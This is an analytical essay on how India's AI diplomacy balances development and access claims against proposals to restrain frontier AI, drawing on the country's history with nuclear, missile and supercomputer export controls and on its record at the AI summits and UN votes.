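# India's AI diplomacy between development claims and frontier AI safety

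## What India wants from AI governance, and how to tell a bridge from an amplifier

AI governance is the laws, technical standards and international agreements through which governments try to steer how companies build and use artificial intelligence. India has been prominent in international AI governance since 2023. It signed the first joint statement by governments on the dangers of the most advanced systems, co-chaired a world summit on AI in Paris in 2025 and hosted the next one in New Delhi in February 2026. Throughout, its leaders have argued that the rules should widen poorer countries' access to the technology. A government can worry about the dangers of AI and also demand access to it, but the two positions become harder to reconcile when somebody proposes that the leading AI companies slow down or stop.

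### Four terms

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build these models, which include Anthropic's Claude. Models that were frontier last year are ordinary now, so anyone drafting a rule has to set a threshold. They can base it on what a model can do in tests or on training compute, the total number of calculations used to train it.

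*Restraint* is an agreed limit on building or releasing such models. It may be a pause, a cap on compute or a capability threshold. MK (2026) proposes one version in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, a column in the Indian newspaper The Pioneer. Independent evaluators would work inside the frontier companies, with access to training systems and incident reports, and governments would agree on the capabilities that trigger extra testing or a temporary halt.

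The *containment objection* is that restraint would keep later-developing states behind, whatever its stated purpose. MK favours a pause but warns that American and Chinese companies must not be able to use one to protect their lead. Xavier, of the Centre for Social and Economic Progress in New Delhi, describes a broader worry in *India as a Democratic Tech Power in the Liberal International Order*. Xavier thinks Indian policymakers suspect others of using new technologies to preserve the present order and deny rising powers room to grow. This is an analyst's inference about technology in general, not an official Indian statement about limits on frontier AI.

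The objection is weak against a cap that binds only the companies at the frontier, but much stronger against one that works by rationing chips or access to models. If a cap at the frontier held, it would even narrow the gap, because the leaders would stop while everyone else kept advancing. But the obvious way to enforce a compute cap is to control who may buy advanced chips, and such controls do the most harm to countries that have to import them. The leaders might also keep privately using models that they no longer release.

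The *development claim* is that poorer countries are owed access to AI and compute, and a say in the rules, so that they can grow. One example is the aim in India's AI Governance Guidelines, quoted by Xavier, to "ensure that AI is not concentrated in a handful of firms or geographies." A country can pursue that aim without opposing a pause.

### A very large user with no frontier model

OpenAI (2026) reported more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India in February 2026. In an interview published in November, the company's India head, Prabhjeet Singh, said India had more weekly users than any other country and that the number had doubled since January. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) notes that the claim came without a new total, so more than 100 million remains the latest firm figure.

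India also supplies many AI researchers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical survey, lists 50,460 AI authors and inventors in India in 2025, second to 220,520 in the United States and just ahead of Germany. The data exclude China. With nearly 1.5 billion people, India has only about 3.5 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants, compared with 65 in the United States. It also had the largest net outflow of them among the countries in the data.

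The leading AI models come from outside India. Stanford HAI's chart of notable models released in 2025 has 50 from the United States, 30 from China and five from South Korea. India is not on the chart, which covers only selected places, so its absence does not prove that it released none. In September 2026, sources in the IT ministry described the country as "not at the frontier end of it", according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026). They added that India had never necessarily meant to build frontier models, and that it wanted applications and models that work for its own people. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, says India should become the AI application capital of the world, an aim he repeated in November, according to Rediff's *Union Minister Vaishnaw* (2026).

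As an application capital, India would depend on chips from other countries. Stanford HAI estimates that Nvidia, the American designer, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Even India's flagship projects depend on this supply chain. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) describes a national supercomputer that the Emirati group G42 agreed to set up in India with the American firm Cerebras, using Emirati money and American chips. India contributes legal conditions: its own governance framework applies, and the data must stay in the country.

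Dependence on foreign models became a live political issue in June 2026. Business Today's *Why India's dependence on foreign AI is raising sovereignty concerns* (2026) said that a US government restriction on access to advanced AI lent weight to a warning of "technological colonisation" from Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian model developer Sarvam AI. Nandan Nilekani, the best-known advocate of the opposite view, had championed India as the place where the world would find uses for AI. Ten days after that article, S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in the IT ministry, was in Washington asking for assurances against abrupt cut-offs. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reported that Krishnan wanted reliable, long-term access before India built models such as Claude into its digital infrastructure, and that the American side offered assurances of consistent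 supply to trusted partners.

Sarvam itself shows how hard it is to get out of this position. The company has government support, including preferential access to GPUs, the specialised chips that run AI. In November, *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, by Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, discussed Sarvam's decision to offer a service for running open-weight models (models anyone can download), including several Chinese ones. Serving Chinese models on scarce hardware gives this national champion a commercial stake in both American chip policy and Chinese policy on releasing models.

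India would therefore lose little directly from a cap on the largest training runs, but a lot from a sudden interruption in the supply of chips or of models already in use. It is also exposed to the failures of systems it has no part in designing, which ought to be a reason to want somebody to control them.

### Who makes the policy

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), under its minister, Vaishnaw, leads on AI. It writes the domestic rules and runs the IndiaAI Mission, a programme approved in 2024 that funds models, data, skills, safety work and subsidised computing. In October 2026 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The ministry missed that deadline and in early December attributed the delay to developments in advanced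 models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). Krishnan's trip to Washington shows that MeitY conducts some foreign policy as well as promoting, funding and regulating AI.

The Ministry of External Affairs handles formal diplomacy, which covers United Nations negotiations, relations with Washington and Beijing, and the declarations of groups such as BRICS, a bloc of emerging powers that includes China and Russia. The Prime Minister's Office sits above both ministries and matters most when leaders meet. Narendra Modi co-chaired the Paris summit in person, and Joshi notes that the governments formalised the G42 deal during Modi's state visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2026.

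This division of labour affects how much readers can infer from a statement. Unnamed officials at MeitY can describe what the ministry thinks about Indian research without committing the diplomats to anything. A leaders' declaration commits India more formally, but its wording is a compromise with other governments. A speech by the prime minister is the clearest evidence of the position India wants to present in public, though it may not instruct anyone to act.

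Most such speeches have been given at a series of summits. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain followed with a meeting in Seoul in May 2024, France with the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and India with the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Geneva is due to host the next in 2027. The agenda changed along with the official names, from safety to action to impact. *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms*, an opinion post published on the OECD's AI policy site before the New Delhi meeting, describes the early summits as defining the risks, Paris as a turn towards implementation and New Delhi as the place to ask for measurable results. The move away from frontier risk thus began before India hosted a summit, although India contributed to it as co-chair in Paris.

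### Three roles and the evidence for each

A *bridge* is a state that brings leading and trailing powers to terms both can accept, including limits on frontier AI. It has to back some limit in its own name, not just speak sympathetically about safety. For instance, a minister might say on the record that companies should stop above a certain capability until testers have cleared the model. Joining a few dozen governments in a non-binding declaration is much weaker evidence, because signing commits a government to little. A bridge also drafts and circulates terms that the United States and China could accept and that Indonesia or Kenya would not find insulting. Finally, it offers to take on duties or checks in return, such as inspections of its large data centres, licences for its biggest training runs or incident reports that it shares with foreign regulators.

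Drafting may be the hardest of these for India. The most direct way to achieve restraint is an agreement between Washington and Beijing, since American and Chinese companies build nearly all the models in question. Xavier believes that a grand bargain between those two over the rules for technology would be New Delhi's "worst nightmare". If that is right, India has a strong motive to insist on taking part in the negotiations, and to act as a bridge it would have to do so without making the agreement impossible.

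An *amplifier* spreads the containment objection and gathers support for it. Its officials describe restraint as a denial of access. It builds coalitions around that claim, and these leave a public record of joint statements and votes against limits. It also makes access a condition of limits or a substitute for them. For example, it may reject any cap until the gap has closed, or propose a training fund for officials when the question was whether to halt a dangerous project.

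A bridge will also bargain over access, but it sets conditions that others can meet. A government that offers to accept outside inspection of large training runs, provided developing countries get guaranteed access to models and seats on the inspecting body, has named both a specific limit and an achievable condition. A government that says limits must wait until all countries are equal is in effect refusing them, because nobody can meet that condition.

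A *bystander* does neither. It treats limits on frontier AI as a matter for the countries that build it. Remarks from IT ministry sources in September 2026 are close to a pure case. Anthropic's chief executive had just called for slower gains in capability so that safety work could catch up, and reporters asked whether India would slow down too. The sources said the problem lay in frontier models and saw no reason to pause research in a country that was not at the frontier. They did not call a pause containment, and they said the government was worried about safety and was already tightening the rules for reporting incidents. But the question was about India's own research, so their answer leaves open whether India would support limits on research elsewhere. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) reasoned similarly, treating wider adoption and its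 consequences as the more immediate concern for India.

When India stays out of the debate over a halt, it helps opponents such as the Trump administration, which argued that a halt could give China an edge. India is the largest market for ChatGPT, so those who want a limit lose a potential supporter with commercial weight.

The roles describe conduct, so a single government can play more than one. India could offer checks on incident reporting in one forum and denounce chip controls as technology denial in another. Silence is the hardest to classify. MK complains that the BRICS declaration adopted in New Delhi in September 2026 recognised the risks of AI and asked for access but put no restraint on frontier development. That omission is consistent with India being a bystander. It would be evidence of amplification if Indian negotiators had removed a limit that others proposed, or had offered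 the access paragraphs in response to one.

### Why a request for access is not a vote against limits

Much of what India asks for can be done with AI well below the frontier. A crop-advice service in Marathi, or a tool that helps a clinic sort its patients, needs a competent model, cheap computing and good language data, but not another record-breaking training run. A government could press for all of these while supporting a pause on larger models. Krishnan's request in Washington for a guarantee that existing services will not disappear suddenly is likewise compatible with a halt on building their successors.

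A country may even need access before it can take part in safety work. Without computing power or trained evaluators, it cannot test a foreign model itself and has to accept the word of the company or the company's government. *The Global South can shape AI in practical terms* makes the related argument that wider inclusion must come with safeguards, and that poorer countries will need expertise in assessing risk as the tools spread.

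Some requests for access do conflict with restraint, depending on what the access is to. A demand that companies publish the weights of their most capable models conflicts with it because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. So does a claim to unlimited chips for frontier-scale training. If India made either demand a condition of its cooperation, the development claim and the containment objection would have the same practical effect.

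Access can also work against limits less openly. The same OECD post argues that talk of existential risk dominates many international forums and calls for more attention to energy use, lost jobs, misinformation and digital exclusion, while agreeing that research on frontier risks must continue. A host can follow that advice without calling anything denial. But summits last a few days, and negotiators can contest only so many paragraphs. If the passages on access grow from one text to the next while those on dangerous capabilities shrink, restraint weakens even though no government has opposed it.

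## The grievance inherited from nuclear, missile and computer export controls

Indian officials learned to distrust technology controls long before anyone proposed a cap on AI. Between 1974 and 1998 the United States and its allies refused India nuclear equipment, computers and rocket technology, saying they wanted to stop the spread of weapons. Indians call such refusals to sell or share equipment and know-how *technology denial*. Many of the refusals followed rules set by *supplier regimes*, groups of exporting states that coordinate their controls on sensitive goods. The containment objection to limits on AI closely resembles India's old complaint against these regimes, most of which India has since joined.

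### A treaty with a cut-off date

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China meet this definition. These five promised to negotiate towards disarmament and kept their weapons in the meantime. Every other member had to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

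China had attacked India across the Himalayan border in 1962 and exploded its first nuclear bomb in October 1964, before the treaty's cutoff date. The treaty therefore recognised India's main rival as a nuclear power and barred India from ever becoming one. India refused to sign and has never joined. In October 2025 its diplomats were still objecting to calls for it to join, arguing in the Permanent Mission of India to the UN's *India's Explanation of Vote (PRE-VOTING) Nuclear Weapons Cluster* (2025) that treaties bind states only by free consent.

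In May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada had sold India the reactor that helped produce the plutonium, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative*. The 1974 initiative was an American attempt to get exporters to agree on common rules, because the existing ones had gaps. The NPT's article on exports covered equipment but did not mention technology, and France, an important supplier, had refused to sign the treaty.

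The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with seven supplier countries meeting in London. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) dates the group's first meeting to 1975, and it published guidelines in 1978. Its rules let members export reactors, fuel or enrichment equipment only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under IAEA safeguards, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance*. India could not do that and keep a weapons programme.

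India had broken no treaty it had signed. But after selling it equipment for peaceful use and seeing it build a bomb, the suppliers concluded that a buyer's assurances were not enough. This is their strongest argument, and it applies to any technology with both civilian and military uses.

### The supercomputer that never left Wisconsin

The computer controls of the 1980s and early 1990s are the closest precedent for today's arguments about AI chips, because the United States was rationing processing power. *Delayed delivery obsoleted SN1205 before delivery* (2021) reprints Stuart Auerbach's March 1993 news report about them.

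India already had one supercomputer from Cray Research, the American company that led the world in the field. The weather service used it under strict conditions to track monsoons. In May 1992 the Times of India reported that aeronautical engineers had asked to run urgent calculations on it for a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and had been refused. Indian papers complained of American highhandedness, while Cray cited the same articles as evidence that the safeguards worked.

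A second Cray, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, never left the factory. The company built the $10 million machine around 1990. Officials in Washington then argued for two years about how to prevent its use in designing nuclear weapons or missiles, and in December 1992 India gave up waiting. The computer's technology was by then 11 years old, and Cray could not find another buyer.

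India had started building its own machines. In 1987 the government created the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) and spent $10 million, the price of a basic Cray, to develop a supercomputer called PARAM. The engineers linked as many as 256 small, readily available computers to work in parallel. By 1993 the latest PARAM was 28 times more powerful than the Cray that India had tried to buy, though much weaker than the best Crays. It cost about $350,000, and its 14 buyers included universities in Britain, Canada and Germany.

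Americans disagreed about what this proved. Lisa Kjaer, of Cray's Washington office, said the US government had "essentially created competition" for its own industry. Gary Milhollin, who ran a think tank opposed to nuclear proliferation, thought that India's need to build a supercomputer vindicated the policy of making a Cray hard to get. Milhollin had a point if the aim was delay. But the Cray at the weather service came with American conditions on its use, while India could, as Auerbach observed, use its own machines, such as PARAM, in its nuclear programme without restriction.

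The export denials also gave rise to an Indian supercomputer industry that stood to lose business when American suppliers returned. Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray* reported that C-DAC's head, V. P. Bhatkar, complained after Cray re-entered the Indian market that the Americans "don't want the supercomputer industry to develop here". C-DAC had sold 30 PARAMs since 1991, and about a dozen Indian institutions were assembling their own machines. The American offer to sell now looked like an attempt to hold India back, just as the earlier refusal had. American suppliers of AI could meet the same reaction.

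By the late 1990s, American export controls on computers combined a performance threshold with a ranking of countries. A 1998 audit by the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, examined the sale of computers rated at 2,000 to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second to "tier 3" countries, which included India. An ordinary phone now far exceeds that range, and a fixed number written into an AI agreement could become outdated in the same way. In January 2025 Washington again put countries into tiers, this time for AI chips. It placed India in a tier subject to caps, but dropped the rule that May.

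### Rocket engines from Russia

In 1990 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) agreed to buy cryogenic engines from the Soviet agency Glavkosmos, along with the technology to make them. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, and give a rocket's upper stage enough thrust to put heavy communications satellites into high orbit. The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, a 1987 arrangement among supplier countries. Its guidelines restrict technology for rockets that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, and a launcher for large satellites can easily do that.

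On 11 May 1992 the State Department imposed sanctions on both agencies. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992), the terms included a two-year ban on all imports from the agencies and on all exports to them that needed an American licence. A spokesman said Washington could waive the sanctions if the two sides cancelled the deal.

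ISRO's chairman, U. R. Rao, called the guidelines "arbitrary and badly-defined by a unilateral combination of some nations", according to a news item from that month in the Sikh Heritage Education archive (1992). Rao had a good technical case. Armies want missiles they can fire at short notice, and The Wire points out that fuelling a cryogenic engine and loading it onto a rocket takes days. Indian opinion was not unanimous, however. In his column *India should support US on rocket technology ban*, Girilal Jain, a former editor of the Times of India, accepted that, on the face of it, the engine had no military use and Washington had commercial motives, but he thought there might be more to the American decision.

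Rao's case was weaker on the rules themselves. S. Chandrashekhar, who worked on launch vehicles at ISRO's headquarters, had told colleagues that the deal "clearly violated the provisions of MTCR" and that American law made sanctions inevitable. He also doubted that the collapsing Soviet Union could resist American pressure. The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) repeats this account, including the complaint that nobody at ISRO would listen.

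Russia gave way. The Moscow Times' *Rocket Engines to India* reports that an Indian minister told parliament Russia would sell India seven engines but not the technology. In March 1994 the Indian government told the upper house that Washington had set three conditions for lifting the sanctions (Rajya Sabha, 1994). India had to stop importing production equipment and technology for the engines, and assure Russia that it would use the engines only to launch satellites. It also had to commit, as national policy, to missile export controls consistent with the guidelines of the regime, which had not admitted India.

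The Indian government then approved 3.35 billion rupees, about $108 million at the time, to develop its own cryogenic engine, and the minister responsible said India would be able to make such engines in four years, according to The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability*. An Indian-built cryogenic stage first flew successfully in January 2014, about 20 years later. This delay complicates the use of PARAM as evidence that India can build the technology it is denied. Indian engineers got around the computer controls in about three years by combining parts that were easy to buy, but India could not build a rocket engine that way, and it probably could not build the most advanced AI chips that way either.

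### The tests of 1998 and the charge of apartheid

India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pakistan tested its own on 28 and 30 May. American law required sanctions, and Washington cut off most aid, military sales and government credit to India. It also opposed World Bank loans to India and made many Indian laboratories and companies apply for licences to import American goods. Japan and some other donors suspended new aid.

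The best-known Indian defence of the tests came that autumn from Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee. *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998) begins from the principle that the security interests of all nations are equally legitimate. In Singh's view, the NPT was tolerable while it was temporary, but when its members extended it indefinitely and without conditions in 1995, they made the arsenals of the five legitimate for ever. A ban on nuclear tests followed in 1996, after the five had carried out more than 2,000 of them. Its drafters added a clause that the ban would take effect only if India and 43 other states joined. Singh called the clause coercive, since India had already said it would not join.

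Singh argued that China was passing nuclear technology to Pakistan and that nobody punished either country. Most of the world, he said, had its own nuclear weapons or was protected by an ally's, and only Africa and southern Asia were left out. He asked why weapons that kept the five recognized nuclear powers safe would be dangerous in Indian hands, and called the double standard a kind of "international nuclear apartheid".

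This argument exposes hypocrisy well but does much less to show that the tests were safe. A supporter of the NPT could admit that the treaty is unfair and still believe that every additional nuclear power makes war or an accident more likely. Singh also leaves out the Canadian reactor. Some South Asian critics thought the whole argument was a pretext. Himal Southasian's *India doomsday clock* argued that India was more secure in 1998 than ten years earlier, and that it had betrayed its own doctrine that nuclear deterrence was abhorrent. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributed the tests to a new consensus among Indian leaders that the weapons were essential to security, and to a widespread public desire for international recognition.

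In the essay, Singh offered the nuclear powers a choice between universal disarmament and equal security for everyone. Either would end the discrimination, but disarmament would remove the weapons, while equal security might spread them. Demands for equality in AI have the same ambiguity. Countries would be treated equally if a cap stopped every company at the same level, or if every country had enough chips to train a frontier model.

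In the essay, Singh also argues that restraint "has to arise from strength". After the tests, India announced that it would conduct no more, and Singh pointed out that this met the basic obligation of the test ban. India was also ready to negotiate a universal, non-discriminatory and verifiable treaty to end the production of material for bombs. Singh did not object to limits as such, but India accepted the substance of the test ban only after it had carried out the tests it wanted. A country that reasoned this way about AI would want to reach the frontier before it agreed to go no further.

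### How India got into the clubs

Washington began to bargain soon after imposing the sanctions. Strobe Talbott, the US deputy secretary of state, held a long series of talks with Singh. The memoir *Engaging India* (Brookings, 2016) describes them as a mixture of conciliation and contest. The United States lifted most of the sanctions in 2001.

The decisive change came in July 2005, when President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a nuclear deal. India would separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards and continue its moratorium on testing. It also promised to follow the guidelines of the missile regime and the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In return the United States would change its law and ask the other suppliers to change their rules. Congress changed the law in 2006. In India the deal nearly brought down the government,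 because its communist allies thought it tied the country too closely to Washington. In September 2008 the suppliers agreed to a waiver that let them sell India nuclear fuel and reactors, although it had not signed the NPT and still had nuclear weapons. The agreement between India and the United States came into force that year.

India then joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016. In December 2017 it joined the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and in January 2018 the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological materials. Wassenaar's control list includes high-performance computers, so India now has a say in the kind of rules that once held up the Bangalore Cray.

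The missile regime formally gives members no special right to imports. But according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), the United States and others distinguish between members and outsiders in their national controls, so membership should help India obtain satellite technology.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group is the exception. India applied in 2016, but the group decides by consensus and China has insisted that new members first sign the NPT. The 1967 cut-off therefore still works against India, though China now enforces it while the United States supports India's entry. Indian officials still learn this history. CAPF Wiki's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, revision notes for applicants to India's armed police forces, lists the group's origin in the 1974 test, the 2008 waiver and the stalled bid among frequent exam topics.

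Indians draw two lessons from these export controls. The first is that controls favoring the countries that developed a technology first are unjust, and that a country can outlast them by building the technology at home. The second is that a capable and responsible state can eventually join the countries that set the controls. People who stress the first lesson will tend to see a proposed AI limit as another attempt to shut India out, while those who stress the second will ask on what terms India can join.

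Both lessons suggest that capability is rewarded. For 24 years after 1974 India carried out no further tests, and Jaswant Singh complained that its moralistic policy and restraint had brought it no measurable benefits. The waiver came ten years after it tested again. India's record of not selling nuclear technology to others helped, but so did Washington's wish for a strong partner in Asia as China grew. A government that applied this history to AI would invest in its own models and wait for an offer. India may not be able to do that at the frontier, where it has nothing comparable to the bomb that would press other countries to make one. Its claim to a seat would have to rest on its engineers and its huge market.

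### What kinds of treaty India accepts

India is an original party to the conventions banning chemical and biological weapons. The chemical convention gives no group of states special rights. Every member must declare and destroy its stocks, and inspectors may visit the civilian chemical industry as well as military sites. India declared a stockpile and finished destroying it in 2009. *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING)* (2023), from the Permanent Mission of India to the UN, confirms India's continued support for the UN's annual resolution on the convention. India's record under the convention is the best evidence that it will accept intrusive verification when the same rules bind everybody.

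India also rejects some treaties that treat all members equally. It stays out of the convention against anti-personnel landmines because it wants the mines for defence, citing the needs of states with long borders. It has also not joined the Arms Trade Treaty, which sets common standards for weapons exports. In November 2026, India and Israel were the only two states to vote against a UN draft on regional control of conventional arms, moved by Pakistan and Belarus, while 180 voted for it. The New Indian Express' *India, Israel vote against UN draft on regional arms control* (2026) reported that India cited cross-border security concerns.

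So India usually refuses unequal terms, but it may also refuse equal ones because of what it would have to give up. A limit on frontier AI looks easier to accept on this count than a landmine ban, because it would take away nothing that the Indian army now uses. That might change if the armed forces came to depend on frontier models, or if the government decided that India had to build one.

Membership of supplier regimes has given India's diplomats a new argument for staying out of treaties. In explaining its abstention on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2025, India cited its participation in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had once excluded it, as evidence that it already controls its exports responsibly.

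### Autonomous weapons

India has had to vote repeatedly on steps toward a binding limit in only one area of AI, weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and its votes have changed a good deal. In November 2023 the General Assembly's disarmament committee adopted a resolution by 164 votes to 5, with India voting against, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The resolution asked the UN secretary-general to gather views and write a report.

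A year later India abstained. It abstained again when the full Assembly voted in December 2024, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) lists China, Israel, Türkiye and Ukraine among the other abstainers. India gave its reasons in *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (2024), a statement by its Permanent Mission to the UN. It wanted the work to stay in Geneva, where experts meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and regarded parallel talks as duplication. It also voted against two preambular paragraphs, one because it introduced contentious concepts that states had not agreed on and the other because it referred to human rights law and international criminal law.

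In November 2025 India voted for that year's UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations. The resolution passed by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). India thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns. *India's Explanation of Vote (POST-VOTING) Conventional Weapons Cluster* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025) again names the CCW as the right forum and notes that its experts were working by consensus and "without prejudging" the nature of any instrument.

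India's position changed less than its votes did. In both 2024 and 2025 it said that the CCW should balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns. In 2025 it accepted further talks in the CCW, which works by consensus, so any member can block a treaty there. In the General Assembly, a majority could start a process that India was unable to stop.

In November 2026 the CCW's review conference agreed to spend two years elaborating an instrument on autonomous weapons, and postponed deciding whether it would be binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) names the United States and Russia as the main obstacles to a treaty mandate. The conference president told AFP that some countries had objected even to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The outcome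 fits India's request a year earlier to keep the same forum and consensus rule and leave the legal form undecided.

India has also kept its distance from the summits on responsible military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea launched in 2023. It did not endorse the closing documents of the meetings in The Hague and Seoul, although neither was binding. India has acted as if it wants to keep its options open on military AI. A simpler explanation for this than the NPT's division into haves and have-nots or the development claim is that India has hostile, well-armed neighbours and expects autonomous weapons to be useful. The other two do not explain its behaviour very well.

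### How far the nuclear analogy carries over to AI

The link between this history and India's attitude to AI limits is mostly an inference. Xavier comes close to making the link, but for new technologies in general. Raghavan's warning of "technological colonisation" recalls British rule more than the NPT. Officials have often given more practical reasons for their positions. Krishnan asked Washington for a reliable supply, as any large customer might, and the IT ministry sources who saw no reason to slow down cited India's distance from the frontier. Even the AI Governance Guidelines' aim of avoiding concentration is one that a competition regulator might set.

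The memory of past export controls could still affect how Indian officials hear an AI safety proposal, even if they do not mention it. Whether it should affect their answer depends on how similar the proposal is to those controls.

The NPT let the countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them and prohibited everyone else from acquiring them. A cap on frontier AI training would bind the leaders first, and it does not need a cutoff date like the NPT's. A training-compute threshold would apply equally to a company in Bangalore and one in San Francisco whenever either crossed it.

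The agreement would again resemble the Non-Proliferation Treaty if the leaders could keep what they had already built. If governments agreed to stop all training above a certain level but let Anthropic, OpenAI and Google go on using existing models above it, those companies would have a permanent advantage over companies that had not reached that level in time. Indian diplomats could then fairly object that the agreement repeated the treaty's 1967 cutoff. Drafters could reduce the problem by also applying the limit to the use of existing models, or by guaranteeing other countries access to them on fair terms.

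Another difference is that governments control nuclear arsenals, whereas private companies build frontier AI and want to sell it to Indians. These companies lobby against export controls, as Cray did. But a company can withdraw a service for its own reasons, and India would have no treaty or supplier regime through which to object. The company's home government can also order it to cut off customers, which was the fear behind Krishnan's trip.

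AI models also spread much faster than bombs or rocket engines. Denying India a model may achieve little if somebody else publishes the weights of a comparable one, as Chinese developers did with the models that Sarvam now runs. Chips, however, are physical goods made in very few factories, so a supplier can count them and refuse to ship them. The history of the Cray and the cryogenic engine is therefore a much better guide to chip controls than to limits on what the leading companies may train.

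The analogy is weakest on the question of danger. Jaswant Singh assumed that nuclear weapons protect whoever owns them, so denying them to India left it less safe than its neighbours. If the main danger of frontier AI is that its developers may lose control of it, owning such a system does not protect a country from that danger, and an equal right to build one is worth little. But an official who doubts that danger and sees frontier AI mainly as a source of economic and military power can apply Singh's reasoning almost unchanged.

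## What India accepted at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

India votes cautiously on autonomous weapons but has been more willing to join general statements on AI. It accepted five between September 2023 and February 2025: one as chair of the G20, one as host of a ministerial meeting, one as co-chair of a world summit, and two as an ordinary participant. None is a treaty, and none limits what a company may train or release. The statements differ considerably in the dangers they describe and in what they offer poorer countries.

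### The New Delhi texts of 2023

In 2023 India held the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States, China and Russia. The leaders' declaration from the New Delhi summit that September has one paragraph on AI. In it, the leaders promised to use AI for the public good, share its benefits equitably and take a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that also considers the risks. They listed safety among about a dozen concerns, alongside regulation and human oversight, and did not single out the most capable models.

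The paragraph required little of any government, since a government can keep a promise to cooperate on AI and hold "further discussions" of its governance by attending the next meeting. The G20 Research Group's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report* (2024) gave India full marks on this commitment, along with China, Brazil and Germany.

In December 2023 India hosted the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), whose 29 members did not include China, and was about to become its lead chair. GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023), which ministers approved six weeks after the Bletchley summit, listed the risks as misinformation, unemployment, unfairness, misuse of personal data and intellectual property, and threats to human rights and democratic values. It did not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. Ministers may have left those risks to the Bletchley process, since GPAI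 concentrated on applied projects and they welcomed the Bletchley Declaration as a step forward.

The ministers were much more specific about access. They supported India's intention to promote projects that would give researchers "equitable access to critical resources", and named computing, datasets, algorithms, software and testbeds. Rediff's *Global Partnership on AI Adopts New Delhi Declaration* (2023) reports that Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister at MeitY, presented the result as a way of bringing AI's benefits to the Global South. But the ministers' support for India's plan gave no country a right to use anyone else's chips.

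### Catastrophic harm at Bletchley

Britain called the first AI Safety Summit to discuss frontier AI in particular. The summit's declaration of 1 November 2023 is far more direct about danger than either New Delhi text. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed it. Chandrasekhar represented India, according to The Hitavada's *Sunak hails Bletchley Declaration to tackle risks from AI; India endorses pact* (2023). The official copy, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists the countries "represented" and carries no signatures, so India is not, strictly speaking, a signatory.

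At Bletchley, India and the other governments agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Somebody might misuse a model, or its developers might fail to control it because its behaviour did not match human intentions. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they admitted that nobody fully understands what these models can do. The G20 paragraph from two months earlier contained nothing of this kind.

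The declaration places most of the burden on companies. It says those that build unusually powerful and potentially harmful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" to make them safe, through testing, evaluations and other measures. Governments also encouraged companies to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities, but none committed to stopping a company that tested badly. India imports these systems, so it could easily agree that their makers are responsible for safety.

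*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) reports that some countries and companies went further at the summit and agreed that states would test new models before deployment. The declaration India endorsed does not include this commitment.

The development claim appears at Bletchley in a mild form. The governments welcomed policies that could help developing countries build AI capacity and close the development gap, and they wanted a broad range of partners to cooperate. They promised no money, chips or models. But they did not make safety conditional on access, so a country could act on the safety passages without waiting for anything in return.

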